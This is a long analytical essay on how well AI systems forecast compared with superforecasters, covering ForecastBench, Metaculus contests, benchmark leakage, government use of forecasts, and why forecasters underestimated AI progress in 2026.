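In August 2024, more than four years after Cosmic Bazaar began, the UK Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions" in its analysis. This continued demand is better evidence of usefulness than a forecasting organisation's own account of its influence, but it doesn't show that a forecast changed what the government did.

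Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also hired Rethink Priorities in January 2024 to assess and forecast "AI developments, outcomes and risks". It awarded the contract without a competition and later extended it, raising the price from £44,134 to £66,201 for less than three months' work (DSIT, 2024). Officials may have extended the contract because they found the work useful, or only because it took longer than planned. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the government too, but not what Mantic forecast or what officials did with the results.

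The UK government also uses scenarios, which need not include probabilities. In July 2026 its Government Office for Science published five for AI in 2030, ranging from slower progress than expected to a rapid take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials can use them to check whether a policy would work in each. But if a policy works in three scenarios and fails in two, they still need some idea of how likely each one is.

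Forecasts reach other governments through the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the report's chair. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the 2026 edition drew on new research by FRI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Any effect on a government's decisions would therefore be hard to trace.

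The Swift Centre has tried to bring forecasts closer to policy recommendations. It ran a competition that gave entrants its forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as employment and autonomous weapons, and a four-page template like those ministers' advisers use. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, by the competition's organiser, explains that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to recommend what to do.

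## AI systems against the best human forecasters

In 2026, FRI and Metaculus both found that the best AI systems were roughly as good as top human forecasters on short-term questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes FRI's result. An AI system could help when there is no time to convene a panel of superforecasters, such as when an official has 48 hours to make a recommendation.

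Forecasting is also a useful test of AI because the answers to questions about future events can't be in a model's training data. Exam answers can be, so a high exam score may only mean that the model has seen them before. Metaculus adds that question writers can keep making the questions harder, so AI is less likely to reach the top of the scale as it has on many other benchmarks.

### Why tests on past questions leak

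Many developers test their systems on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for events is slow. They give the AI only information from before a chosen date and ask it to forecast what came next. Hindustan Times points out that developers can wipe a bot's memory and rerun the same question with different instructions, which is impossible with a person.

An AI tested on past questions may have access to the answers. Its training data can run past the official cut-off date, and a search for old articles can return newer ones with the wrong date. Telling a model to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus (2026), in a review of its own research and about 80 other works, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models without access to it.

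The review is sceptical of papers that claimed superhuman forecasting on past questions. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But it had scored 0.0999 before its developers statistically adjusted its probabilities, and they did not adjust the crowd's. Another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions.

A later system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecast. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Each forecast draws on many results, so leaks may have affected a larger share of the questions. Knowing the answers to 3% of them would explain the whole difference (0.03 × 0.111 = 0.0033). The developers also tested the system on 64 live questions, but thought these were too few to show whether its accuracy differed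 from the market's.

### ForecastBench

FRI's benchmark, ForecastBench, avoids this problem by using only questions about the future. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software writes from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, which FRI takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Looking up figures and working out base rates helps with dataset questions, and AI does both quickly. Market questions more often require judgment about a one-off event.

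The human scores come from 39 superforecasters, who made their forecasts on 21 July 2024. AI systems have been answering new questions ever since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ordinary Brier scores can't fairly rank forecasters who answered different questions, since some questions are easier than others. FRI therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the estimate is the market's own error:

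adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

where p is the forecast, o is the outcome (1 or 0) and m is the market's probability on the day forecasts were due. If the market gives an event 60%, a forecaster says 70% and it happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

The leaderboard converts these scores to a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

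Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Before converting an adjusted score to the index, FRI adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, works through the superforecasters' market score for August 2026. Their adjusted score of −0.0173 plus the average difficulty of 0.0769 is 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6.

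That score depends on only 57 market questions, because the rest have not resolved. The superforecasters also have 521 resolved dataset forecasts, but the overall score weights the two types equally.

### The July 2026 result

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for two entries from xAI were 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's was 0.14.

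Researchers usually call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, since a test with too few questions would also produce one. FRI acknowledged that the margins of error overlapped substantially, and said the results fitted parity better than a win for AI.

In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led the closest AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By May, AI had caught up with them on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and by August the superforecasters trailed on those questions, 75.6 to 76.6.

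The superforecasters' forecasts were two years old, so they had not become less accurate in those four months. Dominus traced the fall in their index to the pool of questions, whose average difficulty had risen by 37%. A rise in difficulty lowers a forecaster's index even when the adjusted score stays the same, so index scores from different months are not comparable.

Parity came a little earlier than FRI had expected. In October 2025, FRI extended the trend in AI scores and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

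### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after FRI's announcement. Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. FRI accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, but it is unclear which side this favours. Superforecasters may be better now that they can use AI. Metaculus's review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved their accuracy by 24–28%. But if markets have also become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots trade on them, today's AI systems have to beat more accurate forecasts than the superforecasters did.

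Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support the point about discussion, since teams did better than individuals. But FRI used the median of the superforecasters' answers, so they still benefited from having their forecasts combined. The AI systems also forecast each market question only once. ForecastBench is therefore a reasonable test of first answers, but not of the service that Good Judgment sells.

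Good Judgment also considers the questions unrepresentative. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from databases, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new risks and political situations with little data.

Good Judgment cites, as outside evidence, a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s.

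That advantage is small, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064 instead of zero. Interest rates are also a narrow subject. But the *Financial Times* tested the AI system on past decisions, so any leak of the outcomes would have helped it, and it still failed to beat the market.

In Wave 5 of LEAP, which FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. FRI called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group, but Good Judgment objects that many of them also explained why passing the score would mean little. They mentioned the old baseline and the many questions about weather, sport and finance. One added that FRI tests so many AI systems that one of them would eventually beat the superforecasters by chance.

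They raised these doubts months before FRI announced parity, so the doubts were not excuses for that result. Not all of them thought the benchmark was easy to beat. One expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" because a system would have to recognize when not to be confident, and do so across many odd types of question.

FRI promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would answer the complaint about the old baseline, but it appears to have published no results from that round as of early December. Good Judgment doubts that a new round run the same way would help much, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

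### Are AI systems copying the market?

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an AI system could do quite well by repeating that price. FRI had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention this.

Dominus measured how much the price helps AI models. FRI gives its own models the same questions with and without it. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the price accounted for nearly all of the models' apparent skill, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

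Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of so many entries will seem to beat the market by luck. The test used the market price from the day forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price the forecasters had seen, but it was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. Against the older price, which was easier to beat, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who simply copied it.

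Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market:

| | Adjusted score | 95% range | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi don't need the correction, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks before. That is fair for the superforecasters. But FRI singled out Cassi because its market score was already unusually high, presumably on many of the same questions, so its p-value makes luck look less likely than it is.

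However, copying the market price cannot alone explain Cassi's score. A system that repeated the older price would have an adjusted score of about +0.008, and one that looked up the latest price would score zero. Cassi beat both, by slightly more than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

### How a bot makes a forecast

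Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which use different AI models but the same instructions. According to Metaculus, each bot first searches for news about the question. It then gives the model a summary, the resolution rules and about 30 lines of instructions. The model has to note how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, how the question could resolve no, and how it could resolve yes. It also has to keep in mind that the world usually changes slowly. The bot asks for five separate forecasts and combines them.

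More elaborate bots divide a question into smaller ones, search again as they learn more, and use models from several companies. Combining models, like combining human forecasters, helps because some of their errors cancel out. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, prize-winning bots called an AI model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. Cassi's system uses another model to examine the reasoning and produce the final forecast.

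Many developers then recalibrate the result. If a bot's past forecasts of 80% came true 89% of the time, its future forecasts of 80% should be higher. A common method, Platt scaling, works on the odds:

adjusted odds = A × (original odds)^B

The developer chooses A and B to fit the bot's past results. If A is 1 and B is 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). The Good Judgment Project used a similar step to make its crowd's forecasts more extreme, but a B below 1 makes an overconfident bot's forecasts less extreme. In Metaculus's tests, recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, almost as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench.

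Some developers also set upper and lower limits on their bots' probabilities, because a bot could otherwise lose a season's points by misreading one news story. Bots have mistaken open questions for settled ones and made forecasts near certainty. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units.

This extra software has become more important. One of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best of them came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus estimates that good software around a model is worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Building it doesn't require a large company, though, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots that spring.

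### Ten bots against ten Pros

Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro Forecasters on new questions since 2024, in the series it now calls FutureEval. Unlike ForecastBench, this contest gives people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions in the bots' tournament. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots could answer only in the last 90 minutes of that period, without seeing the Pros' answers.

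Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten bots. It picks the bots with the best results on the other questions, so it doesn't select them for good luck on the questions that count. The score for a yes-or-no question is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

using the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%.

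| Season | Average score | 95% range | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 69.8% |

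The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. The result's range is calculated from the p-value Wilson gives.

The Pros have won every time, but their last two leads are too small to distinguish from luck. In spring, they led by an average of 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Scores on individual questions typically differed from the average by about 18 points. If they kept varying by that much, it would take about 800 questions to show that a 1.25-point lead was real.

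The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But the summer average was uncertain by roughly six points either way, so it is also compatible with a real lead of five points for either team. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, and Wilson found no significant change between the two.

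The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the ranges for the second quarter of that year and spring 2026 do not overlap. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its Pros had led every contest "by a large margin". That was fair for the first four seasons, but not for spring or summer 2026.

Individual Pros still have an advantage over individual bots. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Combining bots closes much of the gap. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. But adding weak bots makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.08.

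Metaculus also found that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on questions with a numerical answer and worse on the others, although the samples were small.

One of the 2030 cruxes in FRI's study of disagreements about AI risk depends on a contest much like this one. If the two sides are as close then as these teams are now, luck will largely determine the answer.

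### The Metaculus Cup

Bots did better in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants that ended on 5 September. They took first, second and fifth place, the first time a bot had won. In spring, two people had finished ahead of Preseen's bot, and in early July Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

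Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Differences between the Cup and the contest with the Pros probably explain much of the contrast. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards those who are closest to the right answer for longest, which gives an advantage to a bot that checks the news day and night, while FutureEval counts only the forecast that stands when the question closes. With hundreds of entrants and about 50 questions, the winner of the Cup needs luck as well as skill.

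Rankings in the Cup can also overstate a bot's skill. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people in spring 2026, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He also considers judgment less important to forecasting than he used to. He argues that people often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long, while AI has time to do it. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

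### Questions that ask "what if"

Both contests use questions with short deadlines and clear answers. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would affect unemployment. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. FRI's staff think AI has improved since then but is still behind top superforecasters.

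These forecasts are as hard to check in the real world as the ones OpenAI commissioned about delaying GPT-4, so FRI is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes. It is unclear how well skill at forecasting a game would carry over to forecasting what governments and companies do.

Long-term questions are just as hard to test. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over AI on questions that take years to resolve, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check this. FRI's staff are also unsure how far to trust AI's forecasts of AI progress.

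### Is there a human-level ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI systems will not come to beat the best human forecasters easily, as they did the best chess players. In a passage that *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes, they say AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They argue that much of what happens is random and that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

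Forecasting accuracy must have some limit, since even a forecaster who gives the right probability for an uncertain event cannot expect a perfect Brier score. The dispute is about how much useful evidence human forecasters are missing. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has worked out a similar limit for politics.

Alexander wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than about any of the pair's other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. He later gave about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He was mainly responding to Daniel Reeves, who had similarly argued for a ceiling. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical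 models at forecasting sports results and films' box office revenue.

Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep contests even. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score from guessing 50% every time. Metaculus's Pros beat that baseline by 0.13, so people have already found world events much more predictable than sport.

He then estimates how well AI might forecast, on a scale where guessing 50% scores about −20 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts the best AI forecasters at about 30, professional superforecasters at 35 and the world's best team, under ideal conditions, at 40 to 50. If AI improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on Reeves's simple models, it would score 56. If it improved on them by the margin Samotsvety says it has over ordinary superforecasters, AI would score 65.

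These figures illustrate a modest improvement, but they are weak evidence that it will happen. Both calculations assume that AI will surpass the best human forecasters, which Kapoor and Narayanan doubt. The argument from sport is stronger, but it shows only that the limit is higher for world events than for sport. Human forecasters may already be near the limit for world events.

The 2026 results fit both views, because AI would draw level with people whether it was about to pass them or about to stop improving. If Metaculus's trend for AI models without extra software continues, they will beat the Pros by mid-2027. The same trend had suggested they could pass the Community Prediction by April 2026, but in May they were only close to it. The next Metaculus Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), but another win there would not show which view is right, for the same reasons as in the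 summer.

Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. That may be optimistic if the margin is small, since Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful. They would find it hard to explain a bot team beating the Pros by 20 points, the margin by which the bots lost in 2025, but a lead of two or three points could take several seasons to confirm.

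## Why good forecasters have underestimated AI progress

The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now about equally accurate on most short-term questions, but both have done badly on questions about AI. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. By late November, AI had solved one and helped solve another.

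### The Millennium Prize forecast

The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they can, along with a version that a computer can check. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model on 28 August and had the proof within 88 hours.

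The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, with more human help. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* ("Nobody wants the most famous million-dollar prizes in mathematics") describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge supplied the first strategy and then worked with Anthropic's AI for about six weeks.

The 5% forecast looks poor now, but it was more than twice the base rate. One solution in 26 years implies a 1.9% chance that anyone, human or machine, would solve another of the problems in the second half of 2026.

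Other forecasts from around that time were only a little higher. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* gave a 27% chance. The deadline in the market's title is the end of 2028, but trading closes at the end of 2027. At a steady monthly rate, 27% implied either 7% or 11% by the end of 2026, depending on which deadline traders used. In June, 17 people on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance before 2030. That question is stricter because the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the result.

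Low forecasts had been right until then. The 73 people who answered clearthis and Caracoa's question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at 1%, and none came. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so the case against the forecasters depends on how many similar mistakes they have made.

### Todd's list

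Benjamin Todd, a member of FRI's expert panel, published a list of such mistakes in October 2026. He compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with 18 months of results. These are some of the comparisons that Todd makes:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
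| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

The first forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd himself had given a Millennium solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to expect rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

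Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a person who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

The mathematics and revenue results are more convincing than those for LiveCodeBench Pro and work tasks. FRI reported a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 33% at about the time for which Todd gives 53%, so the two may have used different sets of problems. The figure for work tasks is also uncertain, because both the forecast and the result fall within the range of estimates for FRI's starting value.

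### Base rates and exponential growth

Forecasters usually do better by starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly than by reasoning from one big idea, but Alexander suggests that AI may be an exception. The big idea for AI would be that systems improve predictably as companies add computing power and data.

The usual method can fail even in a simple case. Suppose AI could manage one-hour tasks last year and can manage four-hour tasks now. A forecaster who expects the same gain again would predict seven hours for next year, and one who expects the same rate of growth would predict 16. Someone who splits the difference would predict 11.5. If growth continues at the same rate, that forecast will be 28% too low, and a two-year forecast made the same way will be 42% too low.

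Todd made a mistake of this kind in early 2025. He could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also realised too late that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath fits that second point well. The best score was 2% when AI Digest opened its survey in late 2024, and 40.7% a year later. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about 34-fold, from 0.020 to 0.686. Another 34-fold rise would give odds of 23 to 1, or a score of 96%, by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September. But nobody had both starting figures when Todd made his forecast in August 2025, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

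Some kinds of base rate were still useful. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that extended the recent trend, which is a base rate for growth. Epoch AI likewise thinks that forecasts for the hacking benchmark Cybench were too low partly because some respondents did not extend the existing trend and simply said that the test looked hard. Forecasters who relied on a record of one Millennium problem solved in 26 years may have chosen the wrong base rate. The pace at which AI had been solving harder and harder mathematics problems would have given a different answer, though it would not have shown where a Millennium problem ranked in difficulty.

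Forecasts based on big ideas have not been reliable either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast called Bio Anchors, which compared the computing power available to AI developers with several guesses about how much AGI would need. In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing that more computing power would drive the AI boom. But her median for AGI was in the 2050s, which he considers about 20 years too late. He is comparing it with newer forecasts, since AGI as she defined it has not arrived.

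The basic calculation in a forecast like this is

years remaining = log(computing power needed ÷ computing power now) ÷ log(growth per year)

where computing power includes an allowance for better algorithms. If AGI needed ten million times as much as today, growth of three times a year would take 14.7 years to supply it, and growth of ten times a year would take seven. A forecaster can therefore be right about what drives progress and still be wrong by many years because of one number.

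### One mistake counted many times

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that the pattern needs explaining. Because AI's abilities tend to improve together, they suggest treating all the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one mistake.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI results a 20% chance, and eight of them happen. If the questions are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 13,000, so the forecaster was almost certainly too cautious. But suppose instead that all ten depend on whether AI has a fast year, which has a 20% chance. In a fast year each result has an 80% chance, and in any other year 5%. Each result still has the same chance overall:

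0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

The chance of eight or more is now about 14%, or 1 in 7. A calibrated forecaster could easily be that unlucky.

If the ten questions are independent, a rival who gave every result an 80% chance would put the chance of eight or more occurring at 68%. The outcome would then favour the rival by about 8,700 to 1. If the questions are linked, it favours the rival by only 5 to 1. A single independent question with the same result would favour the rival by 4 to 1, so the ten linked questions provide little more evidence than one.

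This is a good reason not to count every benchmark on Todd's list as a separate failure, but it explains less well why forecasters kept missing in the same direction. They made their forecasts in different years, so they could learn from each surprise before making the next forecast, and some did. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025, and FRI's panel raised its expectations during its first year. But the 5% forecast came after several years of surprises.

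The experts who see the low forecasts as a single mistake also expect forecasts to improve as progress returns to normal. But Todd's forecasts were too low partly because he gave weight to such a return. AI progress has no fixed average to return to, and a run of fast years could also reflect a lasting change in the trend.

### Which questions people ask and remember

People write forecasting questions about subjects that are already changing quickly. They also tend to choose benchmarks on which AI has begun to make progress but still has a long way to go, which leaves much more room for scores to exceed forecasts than to fall short of them.

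An Open Philanthropy researcher found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, numbers of research papers and, to a smaller extent, economic measures. The researcher warned that nobody else had checked the results thoroughly. If the results are right, these forecasters did not generally underestimate AI progress, and a list made up mostly of benchmarks would wrongly suggest that they did.

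Choosing forecasts after the results are known can distort the picture further. If 100 forecasts give perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, about ten results should fall outside them, perhaps five on the high side. A writer who cited only those five would make the forecasts look biased toward underestimation. Todd includes forecasts that did well, but he still chose what to compare.

Lists of questions fixed in advance avoid this second problem. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated all four AI results, so picking examples afterwards cannot fully explain the pattern. AI Digest's questions for 2025 show a weaker pattern. Five of the seven numerical results were above the median forecast, though two of them only barely.

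### Would more technical knowledge have helped?

AI experts were closer than superforecasters on all four of those 2022 questions, which suggests that knowing the field helps. But the researchers whose median forecast for a famous mathematical problem was about 2054 probably knew more about how AI works than most superforecasters do, so general knowledge of machine learning was not enough to forecast accurately.

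More specific knowledge might have helped. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), people working on Navier–Stokes could tell they were getting close. The mathematician Martin Hairer said "everyone agreed" it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to stop relying on the past rate of one solution in 26 years, but would still have had to judge whether AI or people would solve it first. In November 2025, the 230 forecasters on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next one.

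Company staff had another advantage, because OpenAI used a model outsiders could not try. This may be why AI company heads look better on Todd's list than independent experts. But company heads also have products to sell and money to raise, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of their optimistic forecasts come from private results.

Forecasts also vary within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a quarter of the superforecasters on its panel expected AI to score at least 60% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, far above the median expert's 33%. They had the same kind of forecasting record as the other superforecasters, so the usual superforecasting methods do not always lead to a low forecast.

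### Where forecasters expected too much

People have also overestimated AI progress, especially when they named an early date. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 predictions, made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025, whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. The recent ones are mostly about self-driving cars, AGI, automated programming, AI agents and job losses. Elon Musk made six of the predictions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, made three.

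In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a prediction about radiology with a 2021 deadline, and radiologists are still in short supply. In 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable cites a later assessment that put the share at large companies at around 25–30%. It is often unclear whose code or jobs such predictions cover, which makes them harder to score than tournament questions.

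A list of failed predictions cannot show how often such predictions fail, and most of these people were not trained forecasters. But forecasters with good records have made similar mistakes, such as overestimating how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected public concern about AI to grow much more than it did, and Metaculus's date of January 2026 for weakly general AI passed without a qualifying system.

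In most of these cases, forecasters overestimated what AI would change outside a test. Human habits, regulation and physical work can slow these changes. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. This is not a dependable rule, however, because most forecasts of AI companies' revenue, which measures real use, were too low.

Experts have not always underestimated AI. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave dates for 32 things AI might learn to do, such as decoding an unknown language. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the answers several years later and judged them "just right" overall, while noting that it was often a matter of opinion when AI had first done something.

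### Is AI different from other subjects?

In a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues compared 1,014,122 forecasts across 12 subjects. An earlier version is titled *The knowability of the future*. The forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus and covered ten years. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026).

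Forecasts were less accurate on some topics. *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* ("Tel Aviv University study"; Blizovsky, 2026) reports that they were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. On its face, the technology result is evidence against the idea that people underestimate AI, since they expected more technological events than occurred.

But AI is only part of technology, and a small part can disappear in the total. Suppose one technology question in ten is about AI. Of the events to which forecasters gave 30%, imagine that 45% of the AI events happened and 25% of the others. The share for technology as a whole would be

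0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 25% = 27%

Technology forecasts would then look slightly too high even though those for AI were far too low. The figures are invented, but they show that the published result is consistent with either view. Gilead also said in Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות* ("The researcher who checked a million bets and is willing to bet on the election himself") that 80% of the questions concerned sport and the economy, so we can infer little from the overall accuracy about forecasts for technology of any kind.

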